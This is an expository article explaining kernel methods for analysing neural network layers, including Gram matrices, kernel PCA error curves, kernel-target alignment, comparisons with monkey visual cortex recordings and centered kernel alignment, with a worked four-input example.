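# Kernel analysis of deep networks: how internal representations change from layer to layer

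## What is a kernel, and how does each layer of a network define one?

Kernel analysis of deep networks is a group of methods for studying how a neural network transforms its input from one layer to the next. Each layer is a function. The first computes a list of numbers from the raw input, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each later layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last list gives the answer, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. Training sets the weights inside these functions, but nobody specifies what the middle lists should represent. Kernel methods study these lists by measuring how similar they are for different inputs. For example, two photographs of dogs may have very different pixels but produce nearly the same numbers ten layers later.

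The term "kernel analysis" comes from *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks* (Montavon, Braun and Müller, 2011), which studied small networks that classified handwritten digits and tiny grayscale photographs. Researchers now use the same kind of kernels to compare language models, as in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026).

### From activations to a table of similarities

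A layer consists of neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Suppose a researcher runs n inputs through a network and records the activations of one layer with p neurons. These activations form an n by p matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

Two such matrices are hard to compare directly. A layer of 500 neurons and a layer of 4,000 give matrices of different shapes, and even when the widths match, column 17 need not mean the same thing in both. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) says the central problem in measuring similarity between representations is that two networks may generate the same activations except for permuted axes or flipped signs. Subtracting one matrix from the other would then give a large difference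 even though the networks do the same thing.

In a deep network, a kernel compares inputs with each other within one layer at a time. It is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number, their similarity. For k to be a kernel, there must be a map Φ from inputs to vectors such that k(x, x′) is the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(x′), the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Φ is called the feature map, and the space that contains the vectors Φ(x) is the feature space. The Gram matrix is the table of kernel values for all pairs of n inputs, with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains how to recognize a kernel from its Gram matrices without knowing Φ. For any finite set of inputs and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ over all i and j must never be negative.

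Kernels are useful in practice because they give inner products in a feature space without computing the features. For inputs with two coordinates, squaring the ordinary inner product gives the same value as computing the three features (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) for each input and taking their inner product. The saving is trivial with three features but decisive in an example from *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998). For images of 16 by 16 pixels, the fifth power of the inner product corresponds to a feature space of about ten billion dimensions, but this kernel takes only 256 multiplications, a sum and a power to compute.

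### The kernel of a layer

Most work on deep networks uses one of two kernels. The linear kernel is the inner product of the activations themselves, so that the Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ. The Gaussian kernel depends on the distance between two points:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when two points coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how close two points must be to count as similar. With a very small σ, each input counts as similar only to itself, and the Gram matrix approaches the identity matrix. With a very large σ, all the entries approach 1, and the matrix no longer distinguishes between inputs.

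Montavon and colleagues defined one kernel per layer by applying the same Gaussian function to each layer's representation of the inputs. The kernel k₀ compares the raw inputs x and x′, k₁ compares the activations f₁(x) and f₁(x′) after the first layer, k₂ compares the activations after the second, and so on to the output. Each is still a kernel on the original inputs, because passing an input through the layers and then through Φ is itself a feature map. Montavon and colleagues call these "deep kernels", but "layer kernel" is a plainer name that also covers the linear case.

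Using the same kernel function at every layer makes it possible to attribute differences between layers to the network. A Gaussian kernel encodes only the assumption that inputs close together probably have the same label. It doesn't account for the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left of the picture. If a task is hard for the Gaussian kernel on pixels but easy for the same kernel on the tenth layer's activations, the ten layers in between must have made it easier. How easy a task is depends on the kernel, though, and a researcher who started from a kernel with translation built in would find less for the network to do.

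The bandwidth σ can be chosen freely, and in practice the choice matters fairly little. Montavon and colleagues tried short, middle and long values from the range of distances between pairs of inputs, and found that the scale had little effect. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, set σ to a fraction of the median distance. Both rules set σ relative to the layer's own distances, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves the kernel unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues also found that the linear and Gaussian kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear one by default.

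### What the Gram matrix keeps and what it loses

A Gram matrix for n inputs has n rows and n columns, whatever the width of the layer. Montavon and colleagues used 10,000 inputs, so each stage of their digit networks gave a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of similarities, whether the stage was the raw image of 784 pixels or a hidden layer of 1,600 neurons. Entry (3, 8) is always the similarity between the third and eighth inputs, so matrices from different layers can be compared entry by entry.

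The drawback is that the table doesn't record what each neuron does. A small example illustrates this and several later points. It has four inputs with two coordinates each, and two labels.

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | + |
| b | −1 | −1 | + |
| c | 1 | −1 | − |
| d | −1 | 1 | − |

The label is plus when the two coordinates have the same sign. No straight line in the plane separates the plus inputs from the minus inputs, since they sit at opposite corners of a square. Call the raw coordinates layer 0. Its linear Gram matrix is:

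| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| d | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

If we rotate the plane by 45 degrees, the two neurons compute (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The first neuron is now active only on a and b, and the second only on c and d. Someone inspecting single neurons would describe this layer quite differently from the original, in which both neurons are active on every input, but every entry of the Gram matrix stays the same. Any rotation or reflection of the activations leaves a linear or Gaussian Gram matrix unchanged, and reordering the neurons or flipping their signs are special cases. This invariance removes the trivial differences that spoil a direct comparison of activations, but it also means that researchers can't use any kernel result to determine which neuron to look at.

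A kernel does preserve the relative strength of features. Let layer 1 hold (x₁, x₂, ½·x₁x₂) and layer 2 hold (x₁, x₂, 2·x₁x₂). The product x₁x₂ is +1 on a and b and −1 on c and d, so the third neuron encodes the label in both layers, but its values are four times larger in layer 2. A linear model with unrestricted weights could read the label from either layer without error, and a later layer of the network could undo the factor of four by shrinking one weight. The Gram matrices still differ. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity because strength affects learning. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, makes its fastest progress along the directions in which the data vary most. They also observed that networks trained from different random starting weights agree on those directions.

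### Centering and eigenvectors

Researchers usually center a Gram matrix before analyzing it. Shifting every activation vector in a layer by the same amount leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, but it changes the inner products, which can all become large. Subtracting the mean vector removes the effect of such a shift. In an implicit feature space the mean can't be computed directly, but Schölkopf and colleagues showed that centering requires only the Gram matrix K. The centered matrix is HKH, where H = I − 11ᵀ/n, I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. This subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. The three layers in the example don't need centering, because each of their neurons already averages to zero over the four inputs.

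The squared inner product does need centering. On layer 0, its features x₁² and x₂² equal 1 for every input, so the Gram matrix has 4 for pairs with the same label and 0 for the others. Centering changes these entries to 2 and −2, which leaves only the label pattern.

An eigenvector of a Gram matrix K is a list of n numbers u, one per input, for which Ku = λu. It can be read as a pattern across the inputs, with the eigenvalue λ as the pattern's strength in the layer. In the example, the labels are y = (1, 1, −1, −1). Multiplying the first row of the layer 0 table by y gives 2 − 2 + 0 + 0 = 0, and the other rows also give 0, so the label pattern has strength zero in that layer. The patterns that do occur there are x₁ and x₂, each with eigenvalue 4. The third neuron adds ¼·yyᵀ to the table in layer 1 and 4·yyᵀ in layer 2. Since yyᵀ times y is 4y, the label pattern's eigenvalue is 1 in layer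 1 and 16 in layer 2.

| Layer | Activations | Nonzero eigenvalues | Label pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (x₁, x₂) | 4, 4 | absent |
| 1 | (x₁, x₂, ½·x₁x₂) | 4, 4, 1 | weakest |
| 2 | (x₁, x₂, 2·x₁x₂) | 16, 4, 4 | strongest |

This is kernel principal component analysis, or kernel PCA, in miniature. Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which data vary most. Schölkopf and colleagues carried it into feature space, where every direction of interest is a weighted sum of the n vectors Φ(xᵢ), so that n coefficients are enough to describe it however many dimensions the space has. The computation has four steps:

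1. Compute the Gram matrix of the inputs.
2. Center it.
3. Find its eigenvectors, sort them by eigenvalue, and divide each unit-length eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives coefficients αᵢ for a direction of length one in feature space.
4. To place a new input x on a component, add up αᵢ·k(xᵢ, x) over the original inputs, with the same centering applied to the new kernel values.

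With a linear kernel, this reproduces ordinary PCA, and the number of nonzero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of neurons. A Gaussian kernel doesn't have this limit and can yield nearly as many components as there are inputs. In the example, a Gaussian kernel with σ² = 2 gives the label pattern eigenvalues of about 0.40, 0.56 and 1.12 at the three layers, compared with 0.86 for each of the two other patterns. The label pattern again goes from weakest to strongest, but it now has a nonzero eigenvalue at layer 0 because the Gaussian feature space already contains products of the coordinates.

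### Fit to a task, and match to another layer

Researchers measure how well a layer's similarities fit a task, which requires labels, and how closely they match the similarities at another layer, which requires only that both layers processed the same inputs. Two layers can match closely and still differ in how well they fit a task. The Gram matrices of layers 0 and 1 are nearly identical, with no entry differing by more than ¼ from its counterpart, but only one of them contains information about the label.

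Kernel PCA is the older of two methods behind work on how well a kernel fits a task. Schölkopf and colleagues trained linear classifiers on kernel PCA components of handwritten digits and reached a test error of 4.0 percent, compared with 8.6 percent at best for components from ordinary PCA. Montavon and colleagues later used kernel PCA to measure how well a layer fits a task, by tracking how the error falls as a linear model receives more of the layer's leading components.

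The other source is kernel-target alignment, which Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues introduced in 2001 in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*. They reasoned that the ideal kernel for a two-class task would return 1 for two inputs with the same label and −1 otherwise, which makes its Gram matrix yyᵀ. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the actual Gram matrix and this ideal one, with each matrix treated as one long vector. When the label vector y is an eigenvector of the actual Gram matrix, as it is in the example, alignment equals its eigenvalue divided by the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The alignment is 0 for layer 0, about 0.17 for layer 1 and about 0.94 for layer 2.

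Cristianini and colleagues did not center their kernel matrices, and Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, showed that this can make alignment misleading. They placed half of the data at (−1, 0) with one label and half at (1, 0) with the other, and added a constant 1 to the linear kernel. Although this task is very simple, the uncentered alignment is only 0.71, while the centered alignment is exactly 1. They then checked how well alignment tracked the accuracy of different kernels on five real data sets. Centering changed little on three of them and helped somewhat on a fourth. On the fifth, Splice, the correlation was 0.95 with centering and −0.45 without, so the uncentered score tended to favor the worse kernels.

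The comparison of one layer with another goes back to neuroscience. Researchers who want to test a computer model against brain recordings have to say which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of tissue, and usually they can't. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a method, RSA, that avoids this problem by computing the dissimilarity of every pair of stimuli within each system and correlating the two resulting tables. *Representational maps in the brain*, a later review, describes how Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and his coworkers used RSA to compare the visual cortex of humans, recorded by brain scanner, with that of monkeys, recorded cell by cell. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists comparing processing stages within a single model among the method's uses. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) does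 this for the layers of a deep network, using the centered cosine of Cortes and colleagues as its score.

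## How does kernel analysis measure how simple a task has become at a layer?

Montavon and colleagues consider a layer well suited to a task if a model built on it can be both simple and accurate. To measure this, they fit a linear model to the layer's d leading kernel PCA components. A smaller d means a simpler model, and the prediction error, e(d), measures its accuracy. Plotting e(d) against d gives an error curve for each layer, and comparing the curves shows where in the network the task became easier. *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (Montavon, Müller and Braun, 2010) introduced the method, and the 2011 paper applied it to more data sets and larger networks.

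### The procedure

The analysis needs a trained network and n inputs with known labels. It runs the same steps at every stage of the network, from the raw input to the output:

1. Pass the n inputs through the network as far as the chosen layer and record the activations.
2. Choose a bandwidth σ and compute the Gaussian Gram matrix K.
3. Find the unit-length eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of K, sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.
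4. Keep the first d eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U. Each input now has d numbers, one per component.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the labels from these d numbers.
6. Record the model's error, e(d, σ).
7. Repeat for other values of d and σ. For each d, keep the smallest error over all bandwidths as e(d).

When the labels are numbers, the linear model in step 5 minimizes the squared error ‖Uβ − Y‖², where Y holds the labels and β the weights. The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors, so the best weights are β = UᵀY. When the labels are classes, the model computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. Its weights are those that make the correct labels most likely, and e(d) is the share of inputs whose highest-scoring class is wrong. Neither version penalizes large weights. Only the limit on d keeps the model simple, so the method makes sense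 only when d is much smaller than n.

With a Gaussian kernel, the leading components vary slowly across the space of activations, and each further component varies faster. When d is small, the model uses only the slowly varying components, so it can draw only a smooth boundary between classes. In a toy data set with two classes, Montavon and colleagues found an error of 0.5 with one component, 0.25 with two or three, and zero with four, as the boundary became flexible enough to follow the data.

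The bandwidth can differ from one d to the next because the best bandwidth tends to shrink as d grows. Montavon (2013), in his doctoral thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, explains that a wide kernel captures a lot of label information in a few components but misses fine detail, which a narrow kernel can resolve only with many components. Choosing the bandwidth with the lowest error uses the labels, but the 2011 experiments tried only three bandwidths, which leaves little room for the choice to make the error look artificially low.

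The procedure skips the centering step of standard kernel PCA. Montavon argues that centering makes little difference when the analysis uses many components, and that it may discard useful information. Centering does matter when d is very small, as in the four-input example from the previous section.

### The four-input example

In that example, the label is the product x₁x₂, which is absent from layer 0, weak in layer 1 and strong in layer 2. The label pattern is a single eigenvector, so the squared error per input stays at 1 until d is large enough to include that eigenvector, and then drops to 0.

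The table gives the number of components needed to reach zero error with a linear kernel and with an uncentered Gaussian kernel (σ² = 4).

| Layer | Linear kernel | Gaussian kernel | Gaussian eigenvalues: constant pattern | x₁ and x₂ (each) | Label pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no number is enough | 4 | 2.58 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.44 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.53 | 0.63 | 1.20 |

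Whether layer 1 makes the task simpler depends on the kernel. With the linear kernel, the task goes from unsolvable to solvable with three components. With the Gaussian kernel, the task still takes four components, although the eigenvalue of the label pattern doubles. Both kernels show a clear improvement at layer 2. The Gaussian kernel requires two components there instead of one only because the leading component of the uncentered matrix is the constant pattern, which is the same for all inputs.

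A different bandwidth wouldn't change the Gaussian counts, because the label pattern ranks above x₁ and x₂ exactly when inputs with different labels are farther apart than inputs with the same label. The squared distance between inputs with the same label is 8 at every layer. Between inputs with different labels, it is 4 at layer 0, 5 at layer 1 and 20 at layer 2. So under a Gaussian kernel, a task becomes simple when the classes move apart, and a weak new neuron that encodes the label isn't enough.

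Four inputs have only four components, and four components can reproduce any set of labels, including random ones, so the two fours in the Gaussian column don't show that the kernel captures any structure. A fit that needs all four components would fail on new inputs. For example, if we hid the label of a at layer 0 and predicted it from its two nearest neighbors, c and d, we would get it wrong, because both have a different label from a.

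Montavon and colleagues guard against this problem by reporting two errors for each d. They get the lower error by fitting and testing the linear model on the same inputs, and the higher one by fitting it on half of the inputs and testing it on the other half. The error with unlimited data should lie roughly between the two.

### How a curve can change between layers

Montavon and colleagues describe three things that can happen to the error curve from one layer to the next:

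- **The new curve is lower at every d.** The task has become easier for simple and complex models alike, which is what a deep network should achieve.
- **The new curve is lower at small d but higher at large d.** The layer has concentrated label information in the leading components and lost some of it on the way. Feature extractors that throw away detail typically do this.
- **The new curve is higher at every d.** The layer has added noise or discarded information about the labels.

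A layer computes its output only from the layer before it, so it can't add information about the labels. A lower curve therefore means the layer has made existing information more prominent.

Montavon's thesis also describes the reverse crossing, where the new curve is higher at small d and lower at large d. This can happen when a layer exposes fine structure that the kernel previously couldn't separate from noise. His example is a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits with a second, fainter digit drawn over each one. The convolution layer, which applies the same small filters all over the image, reduced the noise but increased the number of components that the task needed. The pooling layer, which merges the outputs of neighboring filters, then reduced that number. The final layer reduced both the noise and the number of components. Someone who checked only one small value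 of d might have concluded that the convolution layer made things worse.

### Why a few thousand inputs are enough

The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a Gram matrix are estimates, since another sample of inputs would give slightly different ones. Two results by Mikio Braun and coworkers, from 2006 and 2008, are the reason for trusting these estimates. Montavon and colleagues summarize both results in an appendix.

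The 2006 result concerns the eigenvalues. Let lᵢ be the ith eigenvalue that unlimited data would give, and λᵢ the estimate from n inputs, on the same scale. Then

|λᵢ − lᵢ| ≤ C(n)·lᵢ + ε(n)

Both C(n) and ε(n) go to zero as n grows, and ε(n) is small even for small n. The bound is essentially multiplicative, so the possible error shrinks along with the eigenvalue. If C(n) were 0.05, an eigenvalue of 0.5 could be off by 0.025 and one of 0.001 by only 0.00005, plus ε(n) in both cases. If the margin of error were instead the same for all eigenvalues, the small ones would be impossible to distinguish from zero.

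The 2008 result is about the labels. Suppose the labels follow a function g that is smooth in the kernel's sense, meaning that g results from blurring some other function with the kernel. Let G be the list of its values at the n inputs. Then

|uᵢᵀG| / √n ≤ C(n)·λᵢ + ε(n)

The left side measures how much of g lies along component i. It has to fall as fast as the eigenvalues do, so the leading components contain nearly all the information about g. Random errors in the labels, however, have no connection to the inputs and spread evenly over all n components. A plot of |uᵢᵀY| against i should therefore show a few high values on the left above a flat noise level. The number of components that rise above this level is the relevant dimension of the task for that kernel.

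Montavon shows how this plot relates to the error curve. With squared error summed over the inputs,

e(d) = (u_{d+1}ᵀY)² + … + (uₙᵀY)²

so the error is whatever part of the labels the first d components miss. If the labels came from coin flips, each component would account for about 1/n of the total, and the curve would be a straight line down to zero. A real task with some noise gives a steep drop followed by a gentle straight slope. The bend marks the relevant dimension, and the slope shows the noise level. In Montavon's experiments on the digits with a fainter digit drawn over them, the bend came after about 100 components. With ordinary digits he could not clearly make out a noise level.

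These guarantees hold only for a kernel chosen independently of the inputs, or for a finite set of such kernels. A trained layer's kernel doesn't qualify if the researcher analyzes the same inputs that trained the network. Another problem is that class labels jump at the boundary between classes. Montavon notes that this makes almost any clean classification task look high-dimensional under squared error. He suggests fitting a logistic model, as the 2011 paper did, or restricting the analysis to inputs near the class boundary.

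### How the error curve differs from a linear probe

Researchers more often test a layer with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a property from all of the layer's activations. A probe can put a large weight on a neuron that barely varies, so its accuracy would be the same at layers 1 and 2 of the four-input example. The error curve for a linear kernel differs between the two layers, because the model can use the label only once d is large enough to include the component that encodes it. With a Gaussian kernel, the components are curved functions of the activations, so they can separate classes that no linear probe can, such as two classes that each occupy a pair of opposite corners of a square.

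The number and choice of training examples can also strongly affect a probe's accuracy, because they affect how complex a boundary the probe draws, as Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine*. Kernel analysis puts complexity on the horizontal axis, so a reader can compare two layers at equal complexity.

Montavon and Müller (2012), in *Learning Feature Hierarchies with Centered Deep Boltzmann Machines*, suggest reading the horizontal axis as the amount of training data, because fitting more components takes more labeled examples. The axis then runs from very few examples on the left to plenty on the right. To compare networks, they average the error over all d to get one number per layer.

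This reading is useful for someone who wants to train a new model on a layer's output. It's less informative about the network itself, because the next layer can amplify a weak direction just as a probe can. A layer with a high error at small d may still contain everything the rest of the network needs. The error curve measures how prominent information is in a layer, and a probe better tests whether the information is there.

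### Experiments on digits and small photographs

The 2011 paper tested two hypotheses. The first was that deeper layers give simpler and more accurate representations of the task. The second was that a network's structure controls how quickly this happens from layer to layer.

Montavon and colleagues trained three networks on each of two image sets: 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and 10,000 small grayscale photographs from CIFAR, which cover ten kinds of object such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The plain network had two wide hidden layers and started from random weights. The pretrained network had the same layers but first learned to model the images without labels. The convolutional network had two rounds of convolution and pooling, which build in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image.

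To check the architectures, Montavon and colleagues also trained each one in the usual way on the full data sets and measured its error on new images.

| Network | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Pretrained | 1.3% | 46.8% |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 32.4% |

For the kernel analysis, they trained every network on the 10,000 images until it misclassified only 2.5 percent of them. This made the networks' solutions similarly complex, so differences between the curves would reflect how each network arranged its solution across the layers.

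The results agreed with the first hypothesis. With each layer, a model with fewer components could reach a lower error, as label information moved from many components into the leading ones. However, the analysis used the same 10,000 images that the network was trained on. Splitting them in half tests the linear model on images it wasn't fitted to, but the network had already been trained on all of them with their labels. An output layer that classifies 97.5 percent of these images correctly is almost certain to have a low error curve. This is weak evidence of accuracy on new images, since the plain network's architecture misclassified nearly half of them even after training on the full set of photographs.

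Montavon's thesis provides better evidence. He analyzed 1,000 MNIST test images near a class boundary, and the number of components needed to reach a given error still fell from layer to layer. On the digits with a fainter digit drawn over them, the noise level also fell. In a network with rectifying neurons, which output zero for negative values, most of that reduction happened in the first layer. The first hypothesis therefore holds for new images too, at least for small networks and digits.

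To test the second hypothesis, Montavon and colleagues compared the error at d = 10 across layers. Ten is a natural value because there are ten classes. If a layer gathered each class into a tight, isolated cluster, the Gram matrix would split into ten blocks, and one component per block would be enough to tell the classes apart.

The networks differed in opposite ways on the two data sets. On the digits, the plain network separated the classes from the first layers onward, while the pretrained and convolutional networks did most of the separation in their last layers. On the photographs, the plain network made no progress until its last layer, while the other two spread the separation over more layers. In the 2010 paper, Montavon and colleagues concluded that the best representations arise when a network separates the classes only in its last layers. The photograph results fit poorly with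 that conclusion, because the plain network had the highest test error of the three.

Training, as well as structure, affects where in the network the classes separate. When Montavon and colleagues trained the plain network on digits, the separation shifted toward the first layers if they raised the learning rate (the size of the training steps), penalized large weights more strongly, trained for longer or used fewer neurons. A comparison between two architectures can therefore partly reflect how each was trained.

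Montavon later linked several of these effects to noise in the learning process. He trained networks on digits and introduced noise in three ways: updating the weights after every example, adding a constant to the activations so that training became unstable, and adding random errors to the training signal. In each case, most of the separation moved to the first layer.

He explains this with a network of two weights, y = v·tanh(w·x). The tanh function flattens out for large inputs, so when w is large, small changes to w hardly affect the output. Noisy training pushes w into this flat region, where errors have little effect. But different inputs then produce nearly the same activation, which leaves later layers with less information to use. Convolutional networks are less affected because their first layers can only compute small local features and so can't separate whole classes early.

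A transfer experiment provides the strongest support for the second hypothesis and is less exposed to the problem of reused images. Montavon and colleagues trained the networks only to detect whether an image had been flipped vertically, then measured how well each layer suited the original task of recognizing digits or objects. The plain network's layers were no better for recognition than the raw pixels on either data set, but the first layers of the pretrained and convolutional networks were better. The networks weren't trained on the class labels, so memorized labels can't explain the improvement. However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the convolutional network's advantage existed before training.

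### Comparing networks with the visual cortex of monkeys

Kernel analysis needs only a list of numbers for each input, which can also be the firing rates of brain cells. In a 2013 paper, Cadieu and colleagues used it to compare networks with two areas of the macaque visual cortex: V4, an intermediate area, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that recognizes objects. They chose the method partly because it works with a few thousand images, about as many as they could show to an animal.

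The images showed objects from seven categories, including cars, faces and fruits, on unrelated backgrounds. At the low level of variation, every object had the same position, size and pose. All three varied at the medium level, and varied more at the high level. The monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

For each level, Cadieu and colleagues plotted accuracy, 1 − e(d), against the share of components used and took the area under the curve as the score. The two most capable models they tested were both from 2012. One was a network by Quoc Le and colleagues, trained mainly on unlabeled images, and the other was a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues, trained on about 15 million labeled photographs. The baseline was a simple filter model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

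| Representation | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT cortex | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| V4 cortex | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Krizhevsky network | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Le network | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| V1 model | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

All five representations scored about the same when there was little variation. With more variation, V4 scored well below IT, and only the Krizhevsky network scored as high as IT. Cadieu and colleagues called this network the first learning algorithm they had found to exceed their estimate of IT.

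The network's lead over IT at high variation is small, and it comes from comparing 4,096 artificial neurons with 168 recording sites. When Cadieu and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of sites, their estimate for IT rose to 0.91 at medium variation and 0.75 at high variation. The network scores below that estimate at medium variation and matches it at high variation. The published scores correct an earlier version of the paper, which miscalculated the curves for both brain areas.

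The scale of the scores is also misleading, because the 2013 analysis fitted and tested the linear model on the same images. If the error starts at 1, labels with no relation to the images would give a straight error curve with an area of about 0.5 under it. The V1 model's score of 0.52 would then mean it captures almost nothing about the categories at high variation.

*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) changed the method so that it measures performance on new images. It replaced the cutoff at d components with kernel ridge regression, which uses all the components but penalizes complex solutions. With a penalty ρ, the fitted model keeps a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ) of the labels' projection onto component i, where λᵢ is that component's eigenvalue. The model therefore keeps components with large eigenvalues almost intact and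 shrinks those with small eigenvalues toward zero. Lowering ρ allows a more complex model, as raising d did.

The change makes the measure more sensitive to gradual improvements. In the four-input example, the Gaussian kernel needed four components at both layer 0 and layer 1. With ρ = 0.3, the fitted values reach 34 percent of the correct labels at layer 0, 50 percent at layer 1 and 80 percent at layer 2.

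Cadieu and colleagues measured the error by predicting each image's label from a model fitted to all the other images. A formula gives these errors directly from the Gram matrix, without refitting the model for each image. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test mislabels all four inputs at layers 0 and 1 and labels them all correctly at layer 2, whatever the penalty, so the rising fit at layer 1 would not have carried over to new data.

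The 2014 study used 1,960 images with high variation, and on the new scale the V1 model scored close to zero. To make the comparison with the brain fairer, Cadieu and colleagues also used 80 recording sites and 80 artificial neurons, and added noise to the networks to match the noise in the recordings. These corrections lowered the networks' best scores from above 0.5 to below 0.35. Only a newer convolutional network, published by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in 2013, then matched IT. In a second comparison, with recordings from 40 individual cells, both this network and the Krizhevsky network did better than IT. The added noise reduced performance more than real recording noise did, so the corrections, if anything, favored the brain.

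A conventional test, training a linear classifier on 80 percent of the images and testing it on the rest, produced much the same ranking as the kernel analysis. At least for these images, the main additional finding from the kernel curves was that the ranking held at every level of complexity.

A network could perform as well as IT and still represent images differently. Cadieu and colleagues also tried to predict the responses at each IT site from the networks' activations. The Zeiler and Fergus network left more than 40 percent of the explainable variation unaccounted for. Recordings from V4 predicted IT about as well as the networks did, even though V4 was far worse at the recognition task.

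An error curve doesn't show such differences, because it depends only on the part of a representation that relates to the labels. Montavon's thesis proposes comparing two kernels without labels, by measuring how much their leading components overlap. If uᵢ and u′ⱼ are the eigenvectors of the two Gram matrices, the overlap s(d) is the sum of (uᵢᵀu′ⱼ)² over the first d components of each, divided by n. The overlap always reaches 1 when d equals n, so the comparison depends on how quickly it rises as d increases.

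## How does centered kernel alignment compare two layers?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers with a single score between 0 and 1. Montavon's overlap also compares two layers without labels, but it gives a different score for each number of components d. CKA avoids this by weighting each component by its eigenvalue instead of keeping only the first d. Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in 2019 for comparing neural networks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes it as one of the most widely used measures for this purpose.

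### Similar inputs and similar features

Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers for the same n inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. A simple way to compare their Gram matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, is to multiply matching entries and add up the products. The sum is large when pairs of inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

This sum equals tr(XXᵀYYᵀ), where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Moving the last factor to the front doesn't change a trace, so

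tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the inner product of one neuron in the second layer with one neuron in the first, taken across the inputs. Since the columns are centered, dividing it by n − 1 gives the covariance of the two neurons. Comparing how two layers relate the inputs to one another therefore amounts to comparing every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other.

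For layers 0 and 1 of the four-input example, both sides of the identity equal 32. On the left side, the four diagonal entries contribute 2 × 2.25 each and four others contribute −2 × −1.75 each. On the right side, x₁ and x₂ each have an inner product of 4 with their copy in the other layer, and all other pairs of neurons give 0, so the sum is 4² + 4².

The identity also reduces computation. With 10,000 inputs and layers of 500 and 4,000 neurons, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has two million.

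The sum grows with the size of the activations, so it needs normalizing. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖)

With a linear kernel, centered kernel alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two layers' centered Gram matrices. It can't be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares. It is 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other, and 1 when the two Gram matrices are proportional. Statisticians had already used the same quantity for decades under the names RV coefficient and Tucker's congruence coefficient.

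### HSIC and the general formula

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the numerator to other kernels. Arthur Gretton and coworkers proposed it in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. For Gram matrices K and L, the estimate from n inputs is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where H is the centering matrix from the first section. With linear kernels, HSIC is the sum of squared covariances between neurons. With other kernels, it is the same sum taken over the features in the two feature spaces. Normalizing it gives the general form of CKA:

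CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K)·HSIC(L, L))

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two sets of variables are independent. With a linear kernel, it can be zero even when they are dependent. In the four-input example, neither x₁ nor x₂ correlates with the label, so linear CKA between layer 0 and the labels is 0, even though the two coordinates together determine the label. With a Gaussian kernel (σ² = 2) on layer 0, CKA with the labels is 0.31. Kornblith and colleagues caution that HSIC does not estimate mutual information, so a score doesn't measure the amount of shared information.

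### The four-input example

The Gram matrices of the three layers share their eigenvectors, so the linear CKA between two layers is the cosine between their lists of eigenvalues. For the patterns x₁, x₂ and the label, the eigenvalues are (4, 4, 0) in layer 0, (4, 4, 1) in layer 1 and (4, 4, 16) in layer 2. The linear CKA between layers 0 and 1 is 32/√(32 × 33) = 0.985.

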